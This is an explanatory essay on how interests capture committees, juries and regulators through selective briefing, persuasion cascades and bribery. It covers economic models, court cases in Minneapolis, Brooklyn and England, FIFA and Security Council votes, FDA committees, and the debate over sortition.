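A three-member body in which two votes pass a project is enough to show how. As before, 30 projects in 100 are good, and each member wants at least an even chance that a project is good. The interest sends each member a private note recommending yes or no, and it writes the notes by a rule that it announces and follows.

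| Project | 99 times in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | All three notes recommend yes | Two recommend yes, one recommends no |
| Bad | All three notes recommend yes | One recommends yes, two recommend no |

Suppose the other members follow their notes. If a member has a yes note, her vote decides the outcome only when exactly one of the others also has a yes note. That happens only when the project is good, so she votes yes. If she has a no note, her vote decides the outcome only when exactly one of the others has a yes note. That happens only when the project is bad, so she votes no. Everyone therefore follows the notes, and the interest gets all the good projects approved, along with 99 percent of the bad ones.

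This resembles how Dal Bó's developer bought five votes for almost nothing by making sure that none of them was pivotal. Here too, a member's vote almost never decides the outcome, and the interest has arranged for the rare cases in which it does to be reassuring.

The scheme fails if the members show one another their notes. Three yes notes are equally common for good and bad projects, so members who see all three would still put the chance of a good project at 30 percent and vote no. But Bardhi and Guo caution that members may not share what they know. Even if they would all agree after pooling their information, they could either share it honestly or say nothing informative and follow their private briefings.

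Under a unanimity rule, private and public briefings have the same effect. A member's yes vote matters only if everyone else also votes yes, so even when briefed privately, she decides as though she had seen the others' favourable briefings.

How the interest divides the evidence does matter under unanimity. Regulators often judge separate aspects of a project, and the law may require that each receive evidence only on her own aspect. Bardhi and Guo consider three regulators whose loss from a project that is bad in their area is 41, 40 and 39 times their gain from a good one. Flaws tend to occur together, with 72 percent of projects bad in all three areas and 24 percent good in all three. The interest does best by telling the strictest regulator the whole truth about her area. The other two get evidence that turns out favourable for about 61 and 64 percent of the projects that are bad in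 theirs. They still approve on favourable evidence because they can count on the strictest regulator to stop most of the bad projects.

Bardhi and Guo call such well-informed members information guards. If the losses are 31, 30 and 24 times the gain, the most lenient regulator gets evidence that is always favourable and therefore uninformative. She rubber-stamps, approving without any information of her own. The strictest regulators are never worse off under this division of evidence than under comprehensive briefing, but the others may be. The arrangement is fragile if the interest can also bribe, because it may bribe a guard on whom the other members depend.

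### How one convinced member brings others along

Members may not take the time to read a long technical report. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) builds its model around this problem. A sponsor wants a project approved and controls access to a detailed report on it. A member who reads the report learns whether the project suits her. The sponsor chooses which members receive it, and in what order.

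Suppose a suitable project is worth 1 to a member, an unsuitable one costs her 1, and reading costs 0.2. If she alone decides, her starting opinion settles what she does:

- Below a 20 percent chance that the project suits her, she rejects it without reading.
- Between 20 and 80 percent, she reads the report if she gets it. If she doesn't get it, she approves only from 50 percent upward.
- Above 80 percent, she approves without reading.

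Suppose a project needs approval from both a friendly member and a doubter, who initially put the chance that it suits them at 60 and 40 percent, respectively. Suppose also that any project that suits the doubter suits the friendly member. The sponsor gives the report only to the friendly member, who reads it and approves 60 projects in 100. Those 60 include all 40 that suit the doubter, so when she learns that her colleague has approved a project, she raises her estimate to two in three and approves it without reading the report. Sixty projects pass, of which 20 harm her. If the sponsor had briefed her instead, only 40 would have passed.

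Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It can persuade even a member who would refuse to read the report. If 30 of 100 projects suit the friendly member, and only 18, all among those 30, suit her colleague, the colleague alone would reject every project. But a project that the friendly member approves has a 60 percent chance of suiting the colleague, so she follows and all 30 pass.

A supporter can also be too keen to help the sponsor. If the friendly member starts at 90 percent, she votes yes without reading, so the doubter learns nothing from her vote. The sponsor then has to brief the doubter, and approvals fall from 60 to 40. Caillaud and Tirole call the member whose opinion moves the others the informational pivot. She is sympathetic enough to say yes often but doubtful enough to check first. Under majority rules, she is usually not the member whose vote completes the majority,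 so the earlier vote-buying models, which count the votes an interest needs, can miss her.

The sponsor may gain still more by leaving members unsure who has read the report. Suppose two members each see a 40 percent chance that the project suits them, and each would raise that to 70 percent on learning that it suits the other. Briefing one of them openly gets 40 approvals in 100. Now suppose the sponsor briefs one member, chosen at random, about 71 times in 100, and otherwise briefs nobody. A member without the report can't tell whether her colleague has it, but it is likely enough that she votes yes. Approvals rise to about 57 in 100, and in half of those cases neither member has read the report. Caillaud and Tirole note that this scheme fails if the members tell each other before the vote that neither has read it. Such talk does much less to undermine an ordinary cascade, since a reader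 who likes the project doesn't want her colleague to doubt it.

In their model, adding veto holders to protect a body can make it easier to persuade. For example, half the people in a pool might be mild doubters, who will read a report and approve 40 percent of projects. The rest are firm opponents, who won't read it but will follow a mild doubter who has read it and approved. One person drawn at random approves 20 percent of projects. Two people who must both agree approve 30 percent, because a pair is more likely to include someone willing to read. This conflicts with Bardhi and Guo's finding that extra members never help the persuader, and the results differ because reading the evidence takes effort here. Another veto holder is a safeguard if members can understand the evidence with almost no effort, but may help the interest win approval if the evidence is long and dull.

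### Should the strictest member decide alone?

Members of a real committee can also make their own enquiries, and Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, adds this to the problem. A lobbyist who always wants approval first designs a study and publishes its result, at no cost to himself. Each member may then privately buy more information before they all vote at once. Akkar asks which voting rule is best, out of every possible way of turning votes into a decision.

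The best rule is to let the most demanding member decide alone. This is the member who would want the most certainty before approving a project without further checks if the choice were hers alone. No other rule approves more good projects, approves fewer bad ones, or requires less enquiry from any member.

The first of the proof's two steps considers a sole decider facing the lobbyist. Suppose she would approve a project if she were 60 percent sure it was good and had to choose at once, but when she can check, she approves without checking only if she is at least 75 percent sure. A study that left her 60 percent sure would lead her to check, and she might find something that made her reject a good project. The lobbyist therefore prefers a study that leaves her either 75 percent sure the project is good or certain it is bad. If 30 projects in 100 are good, she approves 40, including all the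 good ones, without checking any. If she couldn't check, the lobbyist would choose a study that left her 60 percent sure and win 50 approvals, so her ability to check improves the decision even though she never uses it.

The second step is to compare her with any other arrangement. Evidence that satisfies the most demanding member without further checks also satisfies all the others, so the lobbyist can win 40 approvals with the same study under any voting rule. He would choose a different study only if it won him at least as many. Since only 30 projects are good, at least 10 of the approved projects must be bad, whatever the rule. Akkar adds that the result also holds if the lobbyist may brief members privately.

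The theorem needs several assumptions, and a body that people want to capture is likely to break some of them:

- **The members share an aim.** They all want good projects and no bad ones, and differ only in how sure they need to be. In the council of three districts, a sole decider would approve projects that help her district at the expense of the other two.
- **There is one lobbyist.** With a rival paying for studies of his own, the first lobbyist no longer controls what the members know, and the proof doesn't cover that case.
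- **The lobbyist can run any study he likes for free.** Akkar gives an example in which he has only two to choose from. The strict member's sole rule then approves 80 percent of good projects and blocks 80 percent of bad ones, while the lenient member's approves every good project but blocks only a third of the bad. Neither is better in every respect.
- **Members settle on the behaviour that suits the lobbyist best.** If each expects the others to go on investigating, they may all do so, and the comparison between voting rules could change.
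- **The lobbyist can't lie about the result.** Suppose he can turn one in ten unfavourable results into a favourable one. The 60 bad projects that the study would have exposed then yield 6 false successes, and an unsuspecting decider approves 46 projects, 16 of them bad. If she does suspect, a favourable result means only a 65 percent chance that the project is good, which is too low for her, so she must either pay for checks or turn down good projects.

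Fabrication especially hurts a sole decider. The other committee members' votes don't count, so in Akkar's model they make no enquiries. This saves effort when the lobbyist is honest, but leaves only the decider to check his claims when he isn't.

The model also excludes bribes and threats, which change the answer most. In the example of three members who approve at 50, 60 and 75 percent, all 100 projects pass if the strictest member decides alone and the interest bribes her. If all three must agree, bribing her leaves the member at 60 percent as the strictest honest member, and approvals rise only from 40 to 50. When members can't investigate for themselves, unanimity gives the same 40 approvals as a sole decider if everyone is honest, and it loses much less if one member is not. So a body that has reason to fear bribery should probably keep the strictest member's veto but not make her the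 only one who votes. An interest that wants a veto still needs to bribe only one member under either arrangement.

### Can true information mislead a whole electorate?

The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if many voters each have a little independent information, a majority will almost certainly choose the right option. Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, start from a modern version of that theorem and show that a persuader who adds to voters' information can still obtain any outcome, including the wrong option every time. The persuader has to use private messages whose quality rises and falls together, because a large electorate still reaches the right answer after a public announcement.

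Suppose voters must choose between policies A and B, and only the persuader knows which is right. The persuader nearly always sends every voter the correct answer. Rarely, it instead sends almost everyone a blank message and a few people the wrong answer. The voters know the persuader does this, but aren't told which set of messages it has sent.

A voter who receives "A" knows that her vote can decide the election only in a tie. If everyone had received the same clear message, the result would be lopsided, but if most people had received blanks, they would have relied on their own differing information and the result would be closer. So if her vote matters, she is probably in a faulty batch, where "A" means that B is right, and she votes for B. Everyone else with that message reasons the same way, so B wins by a landslide in the usual case, when the whole electorate has correctly received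 "A".

The persuader doesn't need to know the voters' opinions, or even what majority is required. But the result holds in some equilibrium, not in every one, where an equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which nobody would gain by changing her own vote. Heese and Lauermann prove that with the same messages there is also an equilibrium in which the right policy wins. The model does not imply that voters will end up in the bad equilibrium, though they argue that the bad one is less sensitive to small errors in what voters expect of one another.

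The mechanism also works in small groups. An earlier version, Heese and Lauermann (2021), reported that it was effective with as few as 15 members. The later version gives an example with 11, about the size of a jury. The persuader always wants A, which is right only a third of the time, and each member's own information is correct two times in three. The group still chooses A with probability above 93 percent.

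### Do real voters think about being pivotal?

The electorate result requires people to distrust a message that is almost always correct, because it would be wrong in the unlikely event of a tie. If all 11 members believed their messages, they would nearly always choose correctly in the 14 cases out of 15 in which those messages are accurate. Heese and Lauermann concede that their voters are an extreme case, which may describe some people but not all. They cite laboratory juries and shareholder votes as evidence that some voters do consider when their vote would decide the outcome. In a further example, 40 percent of 199 voters take what they know at face value, and the persuader still wins more than 99 percent of the time. That example still assumes that the other 60 percent reason perfectly about ties, which is a demanding assumption for any electorate.

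The scheme of private notes in the body of three has the same weakness. A member who took a yes note at face value would see that such notes accompany good and bad projects almost equally often, and she would vote no. Both results therefore prove that neither majority voting nor large numbers guarantee safety, but they are less useful as predictions of what an interest could do.

The prosecutor's test requires much less of its audience, since the judge only has to work out what a result means. A judge who overlooks how the prosecutor chose the test is easier to persuade than the judge in the model. Cascades also require little, because people follow colleagues they trust without calculating anything. For a body that deliberates together, the more realistic dangers are therefore the choice of studies and the choice of which member hears first. Whoever picks the experts for a citizens' assembly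 has much of the power to choose the studies.

Deliberation should weaken the schemes that depend on secrecy. Heese and Lauermann accept that members of small committees can talk more easily, which may constrain a persuader, but they observe that people with different leanings choose what to reveal based on how it will affect the others. A member who privately favours the bridge may decide not to mention the engineer who doubted its foundations.

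## How have juries, regulators and other small bodies been captured in practice?

A US federal jury can convict only if all its members agree, so every juror holds a veto over conviction. Someone who wants to block a conviction therefore needs only one juror who will take a bribe, which is cheap in the bribery models. In each of two recent trials, plotters targeted just one juror and failed.

### Cash for one juror

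In April 2024 seven people went on trial in Minneapolis, accused of stealing $47 million in a large fraud against federal child nutrition programmes centred on the nonprofit Feeding Our Future. On June 2, with closing arguments under way, a woman left a gift bag holding $120,000 in cash at a juror's home and promised more for a vote to acquit. The juror called 911, according to MPR News' *Man sentenced for juror bribery in Feeding Our Future trial* (2026), and the judge halted the trial. The court dismissed the juror and isolated the others until they reached a verdict. Three of the defendants had joined the bribery plot. The remaining jurors convicted two of them and acquitted the third, Said Farah, on all nine counts, as FOX 9's *Man who bribed Feeding Our Future juror has been sentenced* reports. Farah later pleaded guilty to helping with the bribe.

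Acquittal, like conviction, requires a unanimous jury, so one bribed juror's vote could only have caused a hung jury. Prosecutors could then have tried the seven defendants again.

The plot went wrong well before the money reached the juror. According to the IRS's *Fifth juror bribery defendant pleads guilty* (2025), the plotters gathered $200,000 and promised a go-between, Ladan Ali, another $150,000 for delivering it. Ali told them that she had approached the juror at a bar and that the juror wanted $500,000. She had made this up and had never spoken to the juror. She then kept $80,000 of the cash, having first planned to take all of it, as Sahan Journal reported. She stood to make $230,000 from a plot that offered the juror $120,000 up front. The plotters had ordered a video of the delivery, but it could prove only that she had dropped off a bag. The difficulty in Dal Bó's model is whether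 members will trust the buyer, whereas the buyers in Minneapolis couldn't trust their own messenger.

Even the man who accompanied Ali to the house, a brother of two of the defendants, received 57 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *First Defendant Sentenced for Scheme to Bribe Feeding Our Future Juror*. In July 2026 a judge gave Abdiaziz Farah, one of the convicted defendants, 120 months for the bribery attempt, the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months' imprisonment for role in bribing a juror* (2026) reports.

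In the Brooklyn case, Goran Gogic, a former heavyweight boxer from Montenegro, faced up to life in prison on charges of shipping cocaine to Europe. The court finished choosing his jury on November 5, 2025. Ten days later a man offered one of the jurors up to $100,000 for a not-guilty vote, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Three Staten Island Men Plead Guilty for Attempting to Bribe a Juror*. The FBI had tapped one plotter's phone, and A&E (2026) quotes a recording in which the plotters agree to pay in cash. Click2Houston's *Alleged plot to bribe a juror with $100,000* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the whole jury on November 17, just before opening statements. All three plotters, none of them a defendant in the drug trial, have pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

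Courts draw jurors by lot for a single case, much as organisers draw the members of a citizens' assembly, so an interest can't cultivate them for years beforehand. But in Brooklyn, ten days were enough to find a juror and offer a bribe. The court also lost its jury because of the plot before anyone had voted, so even a failed bribe would have given an interest that only wanted delay some of what it wanted.

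### A robbery trial without a jury

In England a jury of twelve can convict by ten votes to two, so anyone who wants to prevent a verdict must sway three jurors rather than one. Parliament introduced this rule in 1967, partly to discourage people from bribing or frightening jurors, but it did not end jury tampering.

In February 2004 armed robbers raided a warehouse near Heathrow Airport and took £1.75 million, according to Gulf News' *Accused gave graft proof against police*. Three jury trials, described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Twomey, Cameron and Guthrie v. the United Kingdom* (2013), ended without a verdict against John Twomey, one of the accused. Twomey fell ill during the first. In the second, the jury had shrunk to ten when it told the judge that it had reached "a very strong majority decision", and the judge indicated that this was likely to go against the defendants.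 After the weekend one juror refused to come back. The remaining nine could convict only if they all agreed, and they did not. In December 2008, during the third trial, the prosecution told the judge in a closed hearing that somebody was making improper approaches to two jurors, and he discharged the jury.

One senior judge thought that police protection would allow yet another jury trial. The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2009, holding that the proposed protection would be inadequate and would unfairly burden the jurors. It ordered a trial by a judge alone, under a power that Parliament had created in 2003. The trial judge convicted Twomey and three others in March 2010. The European Court rejected Twomey's complaint about the procedure.

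The defence never saw the evidence of tampering. The judges who saw it applied the criminal standard of proof, so the finding deserves some trust, but the public can't tell whether the approaches involved money or threats, or whether either juror gave in. The juror who stayed away from the second trial looks suspicious in hindsight, but no court found that anyone had reached that juror, and jurors in six-month trials have other reasons to drop out.

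The same European ruling covers a second English case, with much smaller stakes. Bianca Guthrie and members of her family stood trial in 2011 for a housing benefit fraud said to have earned them about £112,000. One juror told the court that Guthrie's sister had approached her outside the building and asked for her phone number. The judge questioned the jurors who knew about this and let the trial go on. Two weeks later, while the jury was deliberating, the prosecution told the judge that a woman linked to the family had been in contact with a juror. They had allegedly been in touch about three times and discussed how the jury was voting. The court learned of this contact only because the police had found out about it. The judge discharged the jury and continued the trial alone.

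Jurors in a fraud trial in late 2023 also reported two incidents of tampering, on the fourth day of their deliberations and after ten weeks of trial (Court of Appeal judgment, 2024). The judge continued the trial without a jury. The defendants argued that this was unfair so late in a trial, and that they would have run their defence differently before a judge alone. The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected the appeal, according to 7BR's *When can a criminal trial proceed without a jury* (2024).

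English courts still treat removing a jury as a last resort. In *J, S, M v R* (2010), the Court of Appeal accepted that there was a real danger of tampering but kept the jury, mainly because a two-week trial would not put too heavy a burden on protected jurors. The defendants were accused of conspiring to tamper with an earlier jury.

### Twenty-two votes for a World Cup

Members of the executive committee of FIFA, football's governing body, served for years, unlike jurors, who serve once. Bidders for FIFA's tournaments therefore had plenty of time to get to know them. In December 2010 the committee chose Russia to host the 2018 World Cup and Qatar to host the 2022 one. Two of its 24 members could not vote because FIFA had suspended them after undercover *Sunday Times* reporters recorded them discussing money in connection with their votes. Qatar beat the United States by 14 votes to 8 in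 the last round.

In an indictment that became public in 2020, US prosecutors alleged that South American members of FIFA's executive committee had taken bribes to vote for Qatar, and that Jack Warner, a member from Trinidad and Tobago, had received $5 million to vote for Russia. Qatar and Russia denied buying votes. Even if the allegations are true, they don't establish that bribes decided the outcome. Moving three votes from Qatar to the United States would have produced an 11–11 tie. Members also voted in secret, so a buyer could not have checked how any of them voted. In Dal Bó's model, a buyer who cannot check votes can no longer get them for almost nothing and must pay full price for a bare majority.

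FIFA responded in 2013 by moving the choice of World Cup hosts to its congress, where every national association has a vote. In 2018 the congress gave the 2026 tournament to the United States, Canada and Mexico by 134 votes to 65 over Morocco, and FIFA published how each association had voted. Anyone trying to capture the vote would now need about a hundred votes instead of twelve, although publishing the votes makes it easier to check that each association voted as agreed.

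However, the congress can only choose among the bids that reach it. In 2023 the FIFA Council, the small body that succeeded the executive committee, settled on a single bid for 2030 and opened the 2034 contest only to Asia and Oceania, with a deadline a few weeks away. Saudi Arabia was the only bidder for 2034. In December 2024 the congress approved both tournaments by acclamation. This does not prove that anyone bribed the Council, but anyone who wanted to influence the result would again have needed to persuade only a few dozen people.

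### What a Security Council seat is worth

Payments can also be lawful, and governments make them openly. The UN Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten temporary ones that serve for two years. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members need four of the others even when all five agree, and any seven temporary members can block a resolution together. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, cite a standard index of voting power that gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the total and each temporary member less than 0.2 percent. They asked whether anyone pays for temporary seats despite this small share.

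"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" compares the US aid that developing countries received while on the UN Security Council with what the same countries received at other times, using data from 1946 to 2001 and allowing for worldwide and regional trends. A country that leaves the Council can't stand again immediately, so it leaves on schedule whatever its relations with Washington. A seat came with 59 percent more US aid, or roughly $16 million for a typical member. The evidence for this average effect is weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

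If aid is a payment for votes, it should rise most when the votes matter most. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they can't arrange to serve during a crisis. The table gives the change in US aid for Council members, first in the main estimate and then leaving out each country's years without aid.

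| Press attention to the Council | Main estimate | Without the years of zero aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +3% | −41% |
| Medium | +61% | +33% |
| High | +170% | +40% |

In the main estimate, only the figure for years of high attention is clearly different from zero. Both columns show members gaining most when the Council is in the news, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Much of the 170 percent increase comes from countries that went from no aid to some, and vote buying doesn't predict the 41 percent fall in quiet years.

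The timing of the extra aid fits a payment for the seat. The aid a country received was normal in the year before its election to the Council, began to rise in the election year, and reached about twice the usual level in the second year of service. In the two years after the term, it was back to roughly where it had started. Two innocent explanations fit this pattern less well. If a seat merely drew attention to a poor country's needs, some of the extra aid should have lasted. If countries won seats because their influence was already growing, aid should have begun to rise earlier.

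Some of the money may have gone through UNICEF, whose directors had all been American up to the time of the study. Of the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF gave clearly more to Council members in the newsworthy years, about 63 percent more. The United States has also used penalties, cutting its aid to Yemen when that country refused to vote for force against Iraq.

None of this establishes that the aid changed a vote, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. Diplomats also gauge support before they table a resolution, so most resolutions pass unanimously and the doubtful ones never come to a vote, as happened with the resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A later working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, provides more direct evidence by using records of actual Council votes from 1960 to 2015. It links US aid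 and loans from the International Monetary Fund to those votes, and argues that the United States rewards friendly countries directly but goes through international organisations when the American public would dislike the recipient. However, a government that votes with the United States and then receives aid may already have agreed with it.

### Influence that breaks no law

Regulators are rarely bribed. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic explanation of why they favour the firms they oversee, and it does not rely on bribery. A favourable rule can greatly benefit an industry's few firms, while its cost is spread over millions of consumers who each lose too little to bother finding out. Politicians need votes and money, and the industry can supply both, so Stigler expected industries to seek regulation that kept competitors away or prices up. One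 of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected stricter limits where railways carried freight over short distances, since trucks threatened them most there, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. The data broadly fit his predictions.

A pattern like that falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. A state might have limited heavy trucks because they damaged its roads. Stigler allowed for road quality, but his data on the resulting rules don't show what legislators were thinking or who had spoken to them.

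Drug approval offers more detailed evidence, because individual experts cast recorded votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. The committees hold no veto, and the agency sometimes rejects their advice. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' financial interests with their votes. According to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest*, the data covered almost 1,400 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and on average 13 percent of the participants had a reported interest in a company whose product was under review.

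Members who had ties only to the company sponsoring the drug were more likely to vote its way, but those who also had ties to its competitors were not. This may be because rival payments cancel out, or because companies hire specialists who already think well of their drug. Voting records can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other research has found weaker evidence of bias. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak link between financial ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly *less* likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained their votes better than money did. When the first version of this research appeared, *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*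 (Gaffney, 2015) contrasted it with several recent papers that had concluded the opposite. The bias is probably real for a small group with exclusive ties, but it would be a mistake to assume that every financial tie sways a vote.

Excluding such experts also has a drawback. An abstract of the same research, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports that a law that in effect excluded members with financial conflicts sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. This matters because, in the persuasion models, members who find the evidence hard to read tend to follow a colleague who has read it.

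An interest may also have ties to the people who sit on a committee as outsiders. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative alongside the scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review, and often nobody disclosed the connection at the meeting. These figures are probably underestimates, since Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as free of industry money whenever they couldn't identify its donors. They did not test whether the ties affected votes, but they point out that one or two votes could decide a close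 vote and that at least 60 percent of the committees' votes are not unanimous.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

The best evidence on lawful influence concerns a course that broke no rules and taught only mainstream economics. From 1976 to 1998 the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges invited American judges to a two-week course at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that "the instruction was far more intense than the Florida sun". Business foundations and corporations supplied much of the money. Henry Manne, the legal scholar who founded the institute, recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, with an emphasis on antitrust law. All eleven paid, ten of them within a few weeks. By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties.

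Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured the course's effect on judges' later decisions by matching attendance lists to about 200,000 appeal cases and about a million criminal sentences. Judges who chose to attend might differ from those who never did, so the main comparison is between judges who had just taken the course and judges who took it in other years. For about the first ten years the course was oversubscribed and the organisers admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so changes in judges' decisions are unlikely to be due to changes in the kind of cases they heard.

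After the course, judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions and voted more often against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. Ash and colleagues put the rise in votes against agencies at 16 to 17 percentage points in their summary but at 15 percent elsewhere, which would be a smaller change if it means 15 percent of the usual rate. In the trial courts, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and sentences lengthened by roughly a fifth. The effect was weaker for drug crimes, and one of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, argued for legalising drugs.

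Ash and colleagues themselves connect this result to the model of the prosecutor and the judge. Judges would have seen through crude propaganda, but they had reason to trust economists with reputations to protect, even if they knew that the lectures leaned one way. The course also invited liberal economists, but one regular lecturer recalled that Manne confined them to unfamiliar topics. This is a mild form of selective briefing, since each lecture may have been sound while the choice of lectures favoured one side.

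The estimates are uncertain, partly because judges' votes on the agencies' cases were already shifting in the three years before they attended. Ash and colleagues so can't rule out that some judges signed up because they were becoming more conservative anyway, although the earlier shift disappears in some versions of the analysis. The effects on language and on votes against agencies are both weaker when the analysis weights each case equally rather than each judge's year. The comparison also doesn't show how judges who never attended would have responded.

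It is harder still to call the course capture. The donors had no say over who attended. The study finds no clear effect on antitrust rulings, the subject Manne had stressed when raising money from the donors, though it has only about a hundred such cases from around the time of attendance. The longer prison sentences concern a subject that the course barely emphasised. Whether the rulings against labour and environmental agencies harmed the public depends on whether one thinks those agencies had been going too far, so Carpenter and Moss's question about the public interest has no agreed answer. The study does establish that judges with life tenure, whom nobody bribed or threatened, changed how they decided cases after two weeks of teaching that interested parties had paid for.

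### Why the known cases say little about success

The bribery cases came to light because a juror called the police in Minneapolis, the FBI was listening in Brooklyn, and the prosecution had secret information in the Heathrow case. A juror who takes the money has every reason to keep quiet, and the result looks like an ordinary acquittal or a hung jury.

Suppose, for illustration, that people who refuse a bribe report it 80 percent of the time, while investigators uncover 5 percent of the bribes that people accept. If jurors accept half of 200 offers, the public learns of 80 failures and 5 successes. If they accept only a tenth, the public learns of 144 failures and 1 success. Almost every known attempt is a failure in both cases, though bribery works five times as often in the first. We could therefore see a long list of honest jurors and convicted plotters whether successful bribery is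 common or rare.

Clumsy attempts are also more likely to be discovered. Ali's inventions and the tapped phone in Brooklyn come from plots that left a trail, so known cases may be more amateurish than most.

With regulators, people can make the opposite error and suspect capture where there is none. Everyone can see when a decision pleases an industry, but few can see the reasons for it, so people suspect many honest decisions.

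The studies of the Security Council, the FDA committees and the judges avoid the problem of discovery, because they cover members whether or not anyone complained. But they measure aid, financial ties and votes, which don't show whether an interest turned a decision against the public. Random audits would do better. Brazil's federal auditors chose towns by lottery, so they could catch corruption that nobody had reported. In England, juries can't be fully audited this way, because the law generally forbids jurors to reveal what they said in the jury room. An auditor who drew a random sample of acquittals could look into the jurors' bank accounts but not ask why they had voted as they did.

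## Are randomly chosen citizens harder to capture than officials?

Advocates of sortition, which means choosing office-holders by lot, want to give randomly chosen citizens real power over public decisions, partly because they think wealthy interests would have less hold over them. They see an advantage in members serving once, as jurors do, rather than for years, as FIFA's executive committee did. Critics reply that such citizens might be cheaper to buy than elected politicians and easier to steer.

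Comparing governments can't settle this question because, as Landa and Pevnick (2020) point out in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, no state run by lot exists to study. The nearest modern examples are trial juries and mini-publics, which are randomly selected groups of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and report or decide. Most mini-publics only give advice. Both sides of the debate therefore argue mainly from incentives.

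### What a lottery takes away from an interest

Zakaras's *Lot and Democratic Representation* proposes replacing the US state and federal senates with chambers drawn by lot. These would be close to pure veto bodies, able to approve or reject the elected house's bills but not amend them. They could also force the house to vote on a neglected bill, and they would draw the electoral districts. *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020), by the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, also pairs an elected chamber with one drawn by lot. He regards this as a compromise, since elections hold politicians to account but work against political equality.

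Members of a chamber drawn by lot run no campaigns, so they owe nothing to donors. Zakaras cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who found that on issues that matter greatly to poorer Americans, such as the minimum wage, senators responded to the opinions of their wealthier constituents and not at all to those of the poorest third. Campaign money may not be the only reason, since most senators are well off themselves, but a chamber drawn by lot would also have fewer wealthy members.

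Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that an interest can lobby whoever appoints an official, or help a friendly candidate win, but can't influence a fair draw. A career official may also hope for a job in the industry she regulates, or worry about her standing among colleagues. A citizen who serves for two weeks and then goes back to driving a bus has much less reason to care about either. An interest could still try bribes or violence, but Bagg thinks the police can deal with these more easily than with an unspoken understanding about a future job.

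Short service also leaves less time for bribery. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, describe how Athens drew 6,000 citizens a year for its courts, then used further lots to decide who sat on a given day and in which courtroom. Juries had 501 to 1,501 members and sat for one day, so a briber would have had very little time to find the right jurors. Selection by lot alone gave less protection. The council that Aristotle thought too open to corruption was also chosen by lot, but its members served for a year.

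Finally, members of a mini-public have roughly equal standing. An interest that wins over a party leader may gain a hundred votes, while winning over one citizen in an assembly of a hundred usually gains it one. This makes the assembly harder to capture under majority rule, but it doesn't help against an interest that needs only one member's veto.

### Re-election as a shield and a handle

Landa and Pevnick accept that a lottery removes campaign donors but think it also removes the restraint of having to win re-election. Elected politicians who want to keep their seats can't favour a paymaster too openly. Citizens chosen by lot know that they will leave office however they behave, so selling a vote may be the best way to profit from being chosen. If a trade group becomes known for giving former members well-paid jobs, later members will notice, so the group doesn't need to make an explicit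 offer.

The prospect of re-election can make officials harder to bribe than randomly chosen citizens, but easier to threaten. Suppose an elected councillor values another term at 100, and a favour to a contractor would cut her chance of winning it by 30 percentage points. She would want at least 30 in return. A citizen drawn by lot has no next term to lose, so only his conscience and the fear of prosecution hold him back. But the contractor can also threaten to fund a rival's campaign. If that would cut the councillor's chance by 40 points, she is better off granting the favour for nothing. The same threat would not affect the citizen.

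Whether a councillor or a randomly chosen citizen is easier to capture therefore depends on whether voters are watching. A councillor has a lot to lose by giving in on a widely reported matter. But voters will probably never hear about a favour on an obscure drainage contract, so wanting to be re-elected doesn't deter her from granting it, while the contractor can still threaten her chances of re-election. Random selection looks better in such cases, provided that somebody other than the voters checks the citizen's bank account.

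The job-offer argument is stronger for a permanent chamber than for a panel that meets once. Dal Bó's briber needed a reputation for paying, and so does a firm that wants people to expect jobs. A firm can build that reputation over twenty years of dealing with a citizens' senate, but hardly with one assembly deciding on one bridge. Zakaras would make members accept public scrutiny of their finances for several years after they leave, and would bar them from other political office for five years. The scrutiny might expose a suspicious salary, but the ban covers only political office, so a firm could still hire former members.

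Landa and Pevnick note that many historical systems punished office-holders severely for abuses. But they expect that people who still agreed to serve under such rules would take more risks and enjoy fame more than those who refused, so the body would no longer resemble the public, even if it matched the public in age and income. Compelling everyone to serve would solve this, but they think it would restrict freedom too much, and compare it to *The Hunger Games*.

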